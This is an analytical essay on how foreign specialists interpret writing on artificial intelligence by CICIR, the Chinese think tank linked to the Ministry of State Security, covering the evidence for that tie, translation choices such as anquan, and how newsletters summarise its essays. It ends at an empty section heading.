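# How Foreign Analysts Read the AI Writing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations

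## What CICIR is and what is known of its tie to the Ministry of State Security

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a research institute in Beijing that studies foreign affairs and security. It employs several hundred people, publishes journals, awards graduate degrees and hosts foreign scholars and diplomats. Foreign specialists hold that it belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The ministry discloses very little about how it works, but CICIR publishes every month, so analysts abroad translate its researchers' essays on artificial intelligence and search them for clues about China's security services.

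How useful CICIR's writing is as a guide to official thinking depends on what its tie to the Ministry of State Security consists of and how outsiders learned of it. The tie itself is about as well established as a link of this kind can be, but the details people add are often less well supported.

### From party intelligence to think tank

CICIR grew out of the Communist Party's intelligence work. The political scientist David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), traced its roots to operations during the Sino-Japanese War and dated its start as an institute to 1965. When the Cultural Revolution shut the country's other international relations institutes, CICIR apparently kept a core staff at work, which helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon. In 1980 the authorities made it an "open" unit, free to meet foreigners, which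 Shambaugh says was meant to make intelligence collection easier.

The ministry was created later, in 1983. Greitens explained in *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (2025) that the leadership formed it by merging the party's Central Investigation Department with the counter-intelligence department of the police ministry. The new ministry took over CICIR's administration and budget. Shambaugh added, as many shorter accounts do not, that CICIR's main customer was the party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the senior body on foreign policy. He also wrote that in 1999 the leadership moved the institute back under the party's Central Committee, while the MSS went on paying most of its bills. In 2002, CICIR therefore answered to both the Central Committee and the MSS.

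CICIR's main journal, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (Contemporary International Relations), first appeared in 1981 and has been monthly since 1993. An Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies now covers technology. No unit of that name existed when the US government's Open Source Center listed CICIR's departments in its *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The closest equivalent then was an institute for "information and social development", which studied information security and online public opinion.

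In April 2021 CICIR added a research centre on the comprehensive national security concept, also translated as the "holistic view of national security". Xi Jinping announced this doctrine in 2014. It treats internal and external threats as linked across many fields and puts the survival of the regime first. In a 2021 text, the centre's staff listed AI among the "new frontiers" where threats may emerge, along with the deep sea, the polar regions, the internet and outer space. The centre also published an essay on AI in December 2024.

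### Where the evidence comes from

The US government's contribution is the same profile, which is 34 pages long and dated 25 August 2011. The Open Source Center, which gathered and analysed public material, started at the CIA, according to a page on its products from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Center never officially released the profile, so Americans could read it only through unauthorised disclosure, as Aftergood noted in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (2011). According to a notice on every page, the profile is based "exclusively on the content and behavior of selected media". It is therefore not secret intelligence, though the unauthorised disclosure makes it look like it.

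The media sources vary in quality. The best is a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the MSS, a link Chinese media rarely mention. Much of the detail about what CICIR does for the ministry comes from *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly that the Center's analysts described as anti-Beijing and prone to sensationalise. The analysts also pointed to Geng Huichang, who ran CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and became minister of state security in 2007. They reported finding no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR, and no senior CICIR official who had worked at the MSS.

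Within weeks, the Washington Times (2011) retold all this in stronger terms. It presented CICIR's president, Cui Liru, as a longtime MSS officer working undercover, which the main text of the profile does not say. Its reporter also wrote that most of CICIR's work "involves spying on the United States" and cited charts that count journal articles. The charts show that the United States was the subject of 53 percent of the Chinese journal's articles on foreign subjects and 60 percent of those in its English sister journal.

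Some accounts of CICIR also cite a 2009 report by the Open Source Center as finding that the institute resembles a "Soviet-style intelligence organ". These accounts probably confuse several sources. The phrase is Shambaugh's, from 2002, and the Center's analysts quoted it in a 2011 profile. The *Liaowang* article dates from 2009. Unless a separate report from that year is found, it should not count as a second US government finding. The profile also omits Shambaugh's point that CICIR suffered from "a major identity crisis" over whether to be an intelligence agency, a more independent think tank or a mixture. He wrote that its funding and its main customer would keep it a Soviet-style organ.

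Sources have been less consistent about the claim that CICIR is a numbered bureau of the ministry. *Eighth Bureau* (Pike, 1997), an early reference page, took that number from a single 1996 article in the Hong Kong monthly *Cheng Ming*. Another Hong Kong monthly, *Chien Shao*, objected in 2006 that the Eighth Bureau was the unit that hunts foreign spies. Most writers now call CICIR the Eleventh Bureau. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025), a peer-reviewed reconstruction of the ministry's structure, found that CICIR was the Eighth Bureau in the 1980s and the Eleventh from the 1990s, so the number in *Cheng Ming* was out of date.

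Joske and Jeon have only a little evidence, but it is good because most of it comes from people with no reason to make a case about CICIR. A former adviser to the party leader Zhao Ziyang recalled a roundtable in the 1980s and listed one participant as a deputy division head of the MSS 8th Bureau. Outsiders knew the same man as a CICIR researcher. A bibliography that Xinhua compiled in 1994 names the MSS 11th Bureau as the producer of one of CICIR's periodicals. In a 2013 photograph, CICIR vice president Fu Mengzi speaks in front of a half-hidden caption that introduces him as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau". Joske and Jeon concluded that the MSS calls CICIR the Research Bureau internally.

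There is good evidence that CICIR was the ministry's 11th Bureau until 2018, but not enough to say that it still is, although people usually describe it that way. The ministry reorganised in late 2018 or 2019 and reshuffled its bureau numbers. Number 13, for instance, passed from a technology bureau to counter-espionage. Joske and Jeon still describe CICIR as an MSS bureau, but they leave the current holder of number 11 blank.

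Greitens, a specialist on Chinese internal security, wrote her February 2025 article about the ministry as a whole. She called CICIR an "MSS-affiliated think-tank" and its centre the country's flagship institute on Xi's security concept, one that offers insight into how Chinese scholars and leaders understand security. She took the affiliation as a premise, so her article adds a careful scholar's judgement but no new documentary evidence. The career of Yuan Peng, CICIR's president from 2018 and a champion of the security concept, is stronger evidence. Hong Kong media and later *The New York Times* reported that he resurfaced in early 2023 as a vice minister of state security under the name Yuan Yikun. His move narrows the gap in personnel links that the Open Source Center noted in 2011.

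### Four labels, four claims

Writers who draw on this evidence describe the tie in different words, sometimes on the same website. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs a library of translated Chinese texts. On its *Original Source* page for CICIR's journal, the short introductions place the institute "under" the ministry or call it "affiliated", "linked" or "state security-backed". On the *Original Source* page for the institute itself, one entry for an article about Venezuela describes CICIR as "affiliated with" the ministry, while another, also for an article about Venezuela, describes it as "a bureau of" the ministry. Readers of the first entry will take the article for think-tank commentary, but those who see the second may well think they are reading an intelligence product.

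"Affiliated with" means that CICIR and the ministry have a standing connection, but leaves open who commands whom. It is a safe term, but weaker than what *Liaowang* printed. "Under" means that the ministry can give the institute orders, fund it and appoint its leaders. "11th Bureau of" would mean that CICIR is itself part of the ministry, and that its name is the one the bureau uses with outsiders.

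Calling CICIR a "front for" the ministry means that its research is a disguise for something else, such as recruiting sources or swaying foreign elites. The evidence that CICIR is a bureau of the ministry does not show this. Joske and Jeon keep the two ideas apart. They write that the Research Bureau is "outwardly known as" CICIR, and they use "front organisations" for bodies such as the China International Culture Exchange Center, through which a different bureau ran foreign intelligence and influence operations.

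### Spies, scholars or both

The French journalist Roger Faligot describes CICIR in his book *Chinese Spies* as a rare case of a think tank that presents itself as entirely academic while being "100 per cent integrated into the intelligence service". He is probably close to right about the organisational tie, although Joske and Jeon list his book among several accounts of the ministry's structure that contradict one another and lack clear sourcing. He overstates how academic CICIR claims to be. The Open Source Center found that CICIR's website leaves out the ministry but tells visitors that the institute submits its results to "relevant government departments" and takes on government commissions.

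Academic writers accept that CICIR is part of the ministry but draw a milder conclusion from it. Glaser and Saunders wrote in *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes* (2002) that CICIR is "institutionally under" the ministry, and they compared its role to that of the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, which employed the agency's analysts. The comparison resolves much of the disagreement, because an analyst can work wholly inside an intelligence service and still do honest research, which the service needs in order to know what is going on. Shambaugh likewise called China's foreign policy institutes in general "serious professional research institutions" and warned against dismissing them as purveyors of propaganda.

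Shambaugh also offered the best argument for reading the think tanks' journals. In 2000 the Chinese government published a defence white paper that surprised many analysts with its harsh criticism of the United States. He pointed out that the specifics had been appearing in those journals for a year. The method worked in this case, but the evidence came from numerous civilian and military journals that agreed with one another, and he chose the example after the white paper came out. He gave no count of the themes that filled the journals for a year but never appeared in official statements.

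One serious objection to the academic view is that Shambaugh, Glaser and Saunders learned much of what they knew from talking to Chinese analysts, and Glaser and Saunders themselves say that those analysts' regular tasks include influencing foreign views of China. Two former US officials who spoke to The Washington Times disagreed on this point. John Tkacik, once of the State Department, complained that American scholars take CICIR's people at face value and miss the ministry's agenda. Larry Wortzel, a former military intelligence officer, found them professional and good at explaining the dynamics behind party decisions. Both could easily be right, since they may be describing different conversations.

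### How far the tie carries

If the strong version is true and CICIR is a bureau of the ministry, a CICIR researcher who writes an essay on AI probably answers, through some chain of command, to the MSS. The researcher's institute can probably also reach China's top leaders. Glaser and Saunders described direct channels to every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, a special room where CICIR researchers could read classified party, government and military papers, and a daily foreign intelligence brief of one or two pages for the leadership.

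The byline needs checking first, because CICIR's journal, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi*, also publishes outside scholars. The Open Source Center found that between June 2009 and December 2010, CICIR researchers wrote 26 percent of the journal's articles, and scholars at prominent universities and other think tanks wrote 36 percent. A professor who publishes there has no connection to the ministry beyond the editors' approval of the article.

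Saying that the ministry endorses an essay is a much bigger claim. Glaser and Saunders reported that someone vets open articles for politically unacceptable content, but an essay can pass that check without stating the minister's position. The ministry also has less need for others to speak for it than it once did, since it opened its own account on the social media platform WeChat in July 2023 and makes statements on AI in its own name.

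The same vetting limits what a reader can conclude from what published articles leave out. Before an article goes into the open press, its author or editors usually remove classified information and detailed policy recommendations, and some analysts are reluctant to publish their real views. The frank material goes into internal reports, which foreigners see only by accident. In May 2020, for example, the *South China Morning Post* ran a story about an internal CICIR report, which warned that a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could push relations with the United States into confrontation (Lee 2020, *China's think tanks*).

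The tie to the ministry does not make a CICIR author a spy. CICIR had 380 staff in 2011, of whom 150 were research fellows or associate research fellows. If the institute is a ministry bureau, its staff work for an intelligence service, and a few, like vice president Fu Mengzi, have appeared publicly with ministry titles. But writing analysis for an intelligence service is different work from running agents, and evidence about one vice president does not settle the status of a researcher who writes on AI. That researcher may also know little about the ministry's own use of AI. Joske and Jeon infer that a separate new bureau probably handles data and AI research, and Chinese agencies of this sort send reports to their superiors far more readily than they share them with each other.

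The link between what CICIR writes and what leaders adopt is the weakest of all. Glaser and Saunders ranked six routes by which analysts reach policy makers, with internal reports first and academic articles and books last. They wrote that even when a CICIR report reached the right office, its influence depended on the topic and on whether a leader's staff flagged it. Shambaugh judged that the institute's influence had been fading since the mid-1990s.

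Those judgements are more than twenty years old, and CICIR may well have recovered under Xi. Greitens documents a ministry with a higher profile and apparently more political power, and Yuan Peng's promotion suggests the same of the institute. Yuan also provides the most suggestive case of influence. After the 2008 financial crisis he began to write of "great changes unseen in a century", a phrase that later became a fixture of Xi's foreign policy speeches. But Yuan went on to run the institute, and his slogan had years to circulate. A single essay on AI by a staff researcher is much less likely to have similar influence.

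## How CICIR's AI essays are selected, translated and interpreted abroad

Most foreign readers see CICIR's essays on AI only as English summaries of a paragraph or two. To produce such a summary, someone has to find the text, choose it over others, translate it, describe its source, shorten it and draw a conclusion. An error at any of these steps carries through to the summary, and the reader usually cannot detect it.

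### Finding the text

Foreign researchers get Chinese journals largely through CNKI, a subscription database like JSTOR. Access became harder in spring 2023. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, described foreign research organisations struggling to renew their subscriptions to CNKI and two business databases. They quoted Lingling Wei of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose unnamed sources said that China's internet regulator had told data providers in March to restrict overseas access to academic journals, patents, procurement documents, company registrations and statistical yearbooks.

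According to the same sources, the restrictions on databases began in earnest after American think tanks alarmed senior officials with reports based on open Chinese data. One of these reports was a brief on the Chinese military's access to advanced chips from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that also translates Chinese documents.

Schneider expected the work to become harder but far from impossible, because the party still has to inform a large audience at home and underground services supply CNKI articles. The obstacle remains for CICIR's own journal. When the director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published an article in it in May 2026, the centre's notice, Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026), cited copyright and referred readers to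 the printed issue or CNKI for the full text.

Abstracts reach foreign readers more easily than full papers. A free Chinese index lists *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024), in which Li Yan of CICIR's technology institute asks how AI affects national security and how a state builds the capacity to protect itself. It also lists *从人工智能治理看总体国家安全观的理论贡献* (2024), a short piece by CICIR's Yang Mingjie on what AI governance shows about Xi's security concept. Both deal directly with AI, but foreign commentary on CICIR tends to rely on interviews and web essays, probably because anyone can open them.

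### Who translates what

Readers usually look to four projects for English translations of Chinese writing on AI, but none is a good source for CICIR's work. A web search for CICIR texts at three of them, CSET, Stanford's DigiChina project and the ChinAI newsletter, found nothing. Such a search can miss items that a full catalogue would show, but the texts these projects are known to translate also suggest that they are poor sources for CICIR.

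CSET has an in-house translation team, and much of its work is on official documents, such as Ministry of Science and Technology announcements on AI pilot zones and on the membership of an expert group. More recently it translated China's draft measures on ethics reviews, as Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* reported. DigiChina has published translations and analysis since 2017. Its editor, Graham Webster, said in Stanford FSI's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that the project asks experts in China and elsewhere when it needs context. DigiChina's newsletter posts from January 2023 to May 2025 cover the draft rules on generative AI, a scholars' proposal for an AI law and Xi's message to the Politburo, but none has CICIR in its title.

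Jeffrey Ding chooses articles for his *ChinAI Newsletter* by personal taste, and told McKinsey that he usually translates something he "really enjoyed reading that week". In spring 2026 the newsletter's titles covered topics such as DeepSeek's models and AI surveillance in Chinese universities, and again none mentioned CICIR.

Interpret: China, the CSIS translation library, carries CICIR writing on subjects other than AI, such as Latin America, the Middle East and American deterrence. The only CICIR item on CSIS's *Translation Tag* page for AI is an article about the war in Ukraine. As of May 2026, the library's newer technology translations included no CICIR texts.

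These choices are sensible, since a translator with limited time will choose a regulation that binds companies over an essay that doesn't. Once a translation exists, people use it for years. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute noted in *In Their Own Words* that it had reposted DigiChina's translation of China's 2017 AI plan. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, still cited that translation. The memo quotes Xi, several officials, well-known scientists and a deputy director at Tsinghua's CISS, but nobody from CICIR. MIRI set out to collect statements showing a Chinese wish to coordinate on AI, so a text showing the opposite could not have been included.

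CICIR's writing on AI therefore reaches foreigners mostly through newsletter summaries, and even there coverage is patchy. The May issue of Sinification's monthly digest of Chinese debates, *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), covered CICIR authors on the global order and on Japanese arms exports, but none on AI. The April issue had items on AI, all by people from other institutions.

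One exception is CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), a long essay on relations with the United States that touches on AI. The newsletter Sinocism published it in Chinese and English with the credit "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com". If AI models can draft translations, full translations of CICIR essays should become much more common, and which texts translators choose will matter less.

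### Safety, security and anquan

Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" suggests accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, while "AI security" suggests attackers, spies and, in a Chinese setting, the survival of the regime. A CICIR author can move between these ideas without changing the word, but an English translator has to choose "safety" or "security" each time.

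The choice between "safety" and "security" as a translation of anquan can affect how a whole institution looks. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) printed beside the English one, literally means "China AI Development and Anquan Research Network". The English name uses "safety" for anquan, puts it before "development" and replaces "research network" with "association". The English title of Li Yan's 2024 article instead uses "National Security", "Sense of Security" and "Securitization", where "safety" would not make sense.

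Some writers give both translations. *AI Safety in China #23*, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses "safety/security" in its summary of China's revised Cybersecurity Law. This is clumsy, but it lets readers see that the Chinese term can be translated either way.

Translators can also make a sentence stronger without plainly mistranslating it. *A Reshaped World?*, CSIS's translation of an essay on ChatGPT and national security, calls AI research "a key factor for countries vying for S&T supremacy". The Chinese is closer to "one of the levers" with which countries contend for competitive power in science and technology. Readers are likely to repeat a word like "supremacy" in their own reports. CSIS prints the Chinese alongside the English, so anyone who reads both can catch the difference, but readers of a newsletter summary can't check the wording this way.

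### Getting the author right

An article in CICIR's journal does not necessarily express CICIR's view, because the journal still publishes outside scholars. One is the Tsinghua director, Da Wei, who wrote his article with a doctoral student, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). The same issue carried an article by CICIR's vice-president, Zhang Jian. Sinification summarised both articles and gave each author's post, which is enough for readers to tell which author was from outside CICIR.

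Some descriptions make it easy to confuse the publisher's views with the authors'. CSIS introduces a translated article on Germany by naming the journal and its publisher, "a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security", before saying that the authors are scholars at Beijing Foreign Studies University. Someone reading quickly will think the article shows how Chinese intelligence sees Germany.

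CICIR staff also publish on AI outside the institute's journal, so a search limited to that journal would miss some of their work. Li's article appeared in a technology journal and Yang's in one run by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A December 2024 essay from CICIR's national security centre appeared in *Contemporary China and World*, a title that is easy to confuse with CICIR's own *Contemporary International Relations*.

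A smaller problem is that different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. In February 2025, the commentary site China-US Focus described a Li Yan of CICIR as director of the President's Office. That December, it described a Li Yan of CICIR as head of the technology and cyber institute. These may well be two people whose names differ only in Chinese characters.

*A Reshaped World?* is the essay most likely to be credited to CICIR by mistake, because it deals with AI and national security and appears in the same CSIS list as a CICIR article. It has no connection to the institute. Huang Rihan, a journalism professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, published it in the *Journal of International Security Studies*. CSIS gives their affiliations inconsistently, crediting "scholars from Huaqiao University" in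 its blurb but listing Huang at a different institution on its commentary page.

Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers, the two European specialists who wrote that commentary in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, emphasized rather different parts of the essay. Arcesati stressed the authors' fear of a world of AI "haves and have-nots" and their advice that China share models, data and training with poorer countries. Creemers stressed their worry that chatbots could sway public opinion. Arcesati also forecast that China would try to shape AI in developing markets. The digital networks that Chinese firms already build there are better evidence for this than the essay. Creemers read the essay, written by a professor and a master's student, with a vice-minister's speech, a State Council report and a ministry institute's white paper, and found the outlines of China's approach in the four together.

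There is still a case for reading such work. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that a wider "world of ideas" helps frame it. This is a good reason to read Huang and Yao as part of a debate, but not to treat them as a voice of the security establishment, the party and state bodies responsible for national security.

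### Concordia AI on the December 2024 essay

In April 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarised the essay from CICIR's centre on the comprehensive national security concept. Concordia has an office in Beijing and writes the newsletter in English for readers abroad. The issue identified the author as the head of the centre's office but later referred to "the authors". It also noted that the party's Central Publicity Department had approved the centre's creation.

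According to Concordia, the essay presents AI as the newest, most dynamic and most prominent domain of national security. The risks it identifies include adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to fool a model), the difficulty of explaining what models do, deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption, and developing AI more slowly than other countries. The essay rejects "development first, governance later" as untenable and argues that China should push the technology forward while governing it earlier.

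The authors also accept that scientific innovation can set off catastrophes. They expect AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years", because the party's Third Plenum, a policy-setting meeting in July 2024, included it in its decision. They want to prevent misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, make models easier to interpret, take legal action over AI-driven cyberattacks and involve several kinds of institution in oversight. They also propose an international AI governance body under the United Nations.

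Concordia calls the subject "AI safety", but hardly anyone who works on AI safety in English would count slow progress, one of the items on the list, as a safety risk. It makes sense as a threat to anquan, because a country that falls behind is less secure. Concordia told its readers that the Chinese idea can cover misuse, social disruption and losing the race, but someone who read only the newsletter's opening list of takeaways would miss that explanation.

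Concordia also reported that the essay does not explicitly address scenarios in which people lose control of AI, though it repeats the stock phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". This omission is hard to interpret. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI, where the term generally means simply the opposite of control. An author who asks for controllable AI may think this already covers loss of control, or may never have considered a system that resists its operators.

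Concordia drew two conclusions. The first, that AI governance "has become intertwined with national security thinking", is true, but the Third Plenum had already linked the two five months before the essay appeared, so the essay is better evidence of CICIR following policy than of anything new. The second was that "certain Chinese security experts" believe international cooperation on AI safety is necessary while still pursuing parity with the United States. Concordia was right to limit this to "certain" experts, but "believe" is a little too strong. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already backed talks on a UN institution for AI, and an author at a state institute would probably repeat that proposal whatever they thought of it. The advice on weapons and interpretability is more specific and likely reveals more about what worries the authors.

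Concordia hosts international exchanges on AI safety, which gives it a reason to notice essays that favour cooperation, and its Beijing office gives it a reason to be tactful. These incentives don't seem to have biased its account much, because it reported the missing scenarios and the aim of keeping up with the United States, both of which count against an optimistic reading.

### China Policy on Fu Xiaoqiang

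A month later, another newsletter gave a very different impression of CICIR. Lau (2025), writing with the research firm China Policy, surveyed Chinese commentary on state security after the government published a white paper on the subject. Four sentences cover Fu Xiaoqiang of CICIR, who advises the party to "tighten coordination" between its Central Science and Technology Commission and its Central National Security Commission. Lau writes that combining resources would centralise control over industry, academia, finance and enterprise, and that a big data platform could then link security domains for "AI-powered 24/7 real-time monitoring".

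The newsletter reports that Fu advises the two commissions to work together more closely, a much smaller step than merging them. It attributes only this advice to him by name, so it is hard to tell which of the other views are his. The opening remark that AI gives state oversight "teeth" sounds like the newsletter's own, and "centralise control" could be Fu's goal or Lau's comment on it. The item gives no title or place of publication for Fu's text, which makes the Chinese original hard to trace.

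The largest uncertainty is what the platform would monitor. English readers will think of cameras watching citizens, especially because the newsletter opens with a line about "surveillance of society". But Chinese officials also use "monitoring" to mean watching for hazards. According to Concordia AI, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists animal epidemics and financial anomalies among the risks to monitor. Four sentences are too few to show whether Fu meant surveillance of people, an early-warning system or both.

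Lau calls CICIR "the Ministry of State Security's 11th Bureau", though the bureau number may be out of date. That label makes readers more likely to see one researcher's suggestion as a plan from the secret police.

### One institute, several pictures

In spring 2025, the Concordia and China Policy newsletters gave readers different impressions of CICIR. Concordia presented a cautious institute that worries about catastrophe and wants the UN involved, while China Policy presented an arm of the security services that wants AI to watch the country around the clock. Both summaries may be accurate. Concordia covers AI safety and China Policy was covering state security, and each selected the CICIR material that suited its subject. The two positions are also compatible, since a security official can fear AI as a threat to the state and still want the state to use it.

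In late 2025, Li Yan warned in an interview that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning systems, and that rival powers could misjudge each other. Concordia AI attributed the warning to the "think tank" in its heading and to "an expert" in its opening summary, then referred to "scholars within" CICIR in its conclusion. Li also accused Washington of cognitive warfare and of treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union and Japan. Concordia included these accusations, but quoting only the warning would make her sound far more conciliatory than she was.

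On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began, CICIR's American studies group published the essay that Sinocism translated. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the essay cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. It warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argues that only China and the United States can lead the world to a workable system of governance. Concordia introduced CICIR as one of China's "oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks" and did not mention CICIR's security ties, which it had pointed to a year earlier.

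These three texts show that the silence on loss of control in December 2024 was not an institute-wide position, but they are too few and too different to show that CICIR changed its mind in 2025. The first is a journal essay by the security centre, the second an interview with a technology specialist, and the third a paper by experts on America, timed for a summit. The same newsletter, which looks for this theme, picked out all three.

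## How CICIR's analysis differs from its official message

An accurate translation of a CICIR text does not show whether its author is reporting a conclusion or repeating the official line. The party expects its think tanks to advise leaders in private and promote policy in public. Grünberg and Stec (2024) studied this double role in *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, written for MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. Their account suggests first identifying a text's intended audience, because an author's reasons to be frank depend on who will read it.

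### Four audiences

Grünberg and Stec class think tanks inside a party or government body as "official". These have the most direct influence on policy and the least freedom. They may discuss policy critically, but only elites hear those discussions. CICIR isn't one of the study's four cases and is mentioned only as one of the institutes that resumed visits to Brussels after the pandemic. If CICIR is part of the MSS, it belongs in the official group.

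Of the study's four cases, the foreign ministry's China Institute of International Studies is the closest to CICIR. Its English pages lag years behind the Chinese ones because foreign readers are not its priority. CICIR's researchers often write for foreigners, so CICIR seems to be both an in-house adviser and an "unofficial diplomat", roles that the study illustrates with separate institutes.

Analysts probably benefit most from candour in internal reports. Chinese leaders write comments, called pishi, on reports that interest them, and think tanks compete for these comments. A report that repeats a leader's last speech is unlikely to get one. But an author who knows what the leader wants to hear may still write that because it is safer, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

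Researchers writing in Chinese journals and books gain standing among colleagues by saying something new, and they get past vetting more easily if they put it in approved language. They have less room to say something new in state media commentary. The party wants its leading think tanks to use the mass media to "explain the party's theory" and steer the public mood, so researchers do that job well by repeating the party line and take a risk for little reward if they depart from it.

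When Chinese think-tank scholars write in English, a little candour makes them more credible to foreign readers, but staying close to the official line makes approval for their next trip abroad more likely. According to Grünberg and Stec, what think tanks tell foreigners must match Beijing's talking points, although scholars needn't copy the official wording. But foreigners stop listening to people who only repeat those points. At a Beijing think tank's seminar in October 2023, Chinese scholars complained that the emphasis on official messages made it harder to convince anyone abroad.

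### The official baseline

The minister who oversees CICIR provides the most useful baseline for comparing its analysis with the official message. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), one paragraph deals with technology, and AI is the only technology mentioned there. Chen wrote that AI is developing explosively, that advanced countries maliciously block latecomers from catching up, and that the technology could reshape civilisation and global power. He wanted stronger risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

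CICIR's December 2024 essay had already used that phrase, and the readout of a Politburo study session on AI used it ten days after Chen's essay appeared. Concordia took the phrase as a sign that Chen worries about losing control of AI, though it had been more cautious about the same phrase in CICIR's essay. That caution is right for both essays, because a phrase used this widely is weak evidence of what any one of its users thinks.

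"Controllable" also appears in a second formula with a different meaning. At the Politburo session, Xi called for self-reliance in AI (Xinhua, 2025), and in the Chinese readout, the goal is hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". The concern here is foreign suppliers, not AI systems that escape their operators. English readers who see "controllable" in a CICIR article need to check which formula it comes from.

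The ministry issued its first notable WeChat warning about AI in November 2023. Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* reported that the warning listed data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military, and called for tighter laws, global governance and a crackdown on crime. Later warnings were narrower. One in July 2025 dealt with disinformation and stolen data, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). By March 2026 the ministry was publishing a safety manual for a single AI agent, OpenClaw, with advice on malicious plugins and excessive permissions, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

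The minister's official writing is sometimes more detailed than CICIR's analysis. In his next *Qiushi* essay, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), Chen wrote that technological competition between great powers had reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". He listed uses of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, including fusing intelligence, identifying targets and shaping opinion.

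### What CICIR authors tell American readers

Li Zheng, an assistant research professor at CICIR, wrote *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (2024), one of the more revealing English pieces, soon after Xi and President Biden agreed to start talks on AI. It sorts the risks by time. In the near term, Li argues, no country can let itself fall behind, so governments treat the risks as secondary to the benefits and resist rules as binding as those on climate change or cybercrime. Other countries will therefore put little pressure on China and the United States to cooperate. In the medium term, open-source development will spread AI widely and give transnational "tech elites" more direct influence over it than states or companies have. In the long run, AI could suddenly get out of control before any regulator sees it coming.

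Much of the article's ending follows the official line. Li Zheng says that export controls cannot remove strategic risks and that Washington should not deprive any country of its right to develop AI. Li makes a less familiar argument in the middle of the article, that agreements between governments, even combined with governance by companies, will not be enough to protect the public. This is in tension with Beijing's preference for governance through states and the UN. If no country wants binding rules yet, China presumably doesn't either.

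The article is also relevant to why the December 2024 essay left out loss of control. Eleven months earlier, Li Zheng had called it the biggest risk, though he attributed that view to "some experts". That was already a change from *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (2023), where he listed loss of control alongside jobs and social problems as one of several worries that other people had.

In June 2025 China-US Focus published a more confident article by Li Yan, who heads CICIR's technology institute, and her colleague Fan Xiaoying. They argued that competition in AI ultimately depends on the capacity for development, that American advantages are no longer secure, and that what matters is who can sustain a lead. Xi had been less upbeat in April. According to the Politburo readout, he cited "shortcomings and weak points" in basic theory and key technologies and told his colleagues to face the gap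 squarely. Both can be true, but the published official text was franker about China's weaknesses than the think tank's article.

The tone had changed a year later, when Li Yan (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, responded to Anthropic's decision to limit its model Mythos to selected users, including the American and British governments. The byline identifies Li as director of CICIR's President's Office, so this is probably the institute's other Li Yan. The article calls the arrangement "an exclusive AI club" and warns that China's national security would face "grave threats" if others cut the country off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards.

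Most of the 2026 article's vocabulary was already official. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that Chen had accused countries of forming alliances, monopolising rules and using a head start to build "cyber hegemony". The 2026 article adds the case of Mythos and the judgement that the gap in capability has become dangerous. It also reuses the phrase "development first, governance later". The December 2024 essay, written in Chinese, rejected that approach as a warning to Chinese readers about China's own course. The 2026 article, which reached American readers, uses the phrase to criticise the Western path, which it says China can avoid.

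Tang Xinhua wrote *Plugged in* (Tang 2024) while at Tsinghua University, not CICIR, and China-US Focus gave him the same affiliation a year later. He argued that Washington was moving beyond "small yards with high fences", its policy of tightly guarding a few key technologies, because the policy cost too much and divided its allies. Washington now wanted a "multipolar technology alliance", he wrote, that would give it lasting power over infrastructure, supply chains and technical standards. CICIR authors make similar arguments. When one of them says that the United States wants to write the world's technology rules, foreign readers can't treat the claim as evidence of the ministry's private assessment, because the view is common among Chinese scholars of international relations.

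### One researcher in two languages

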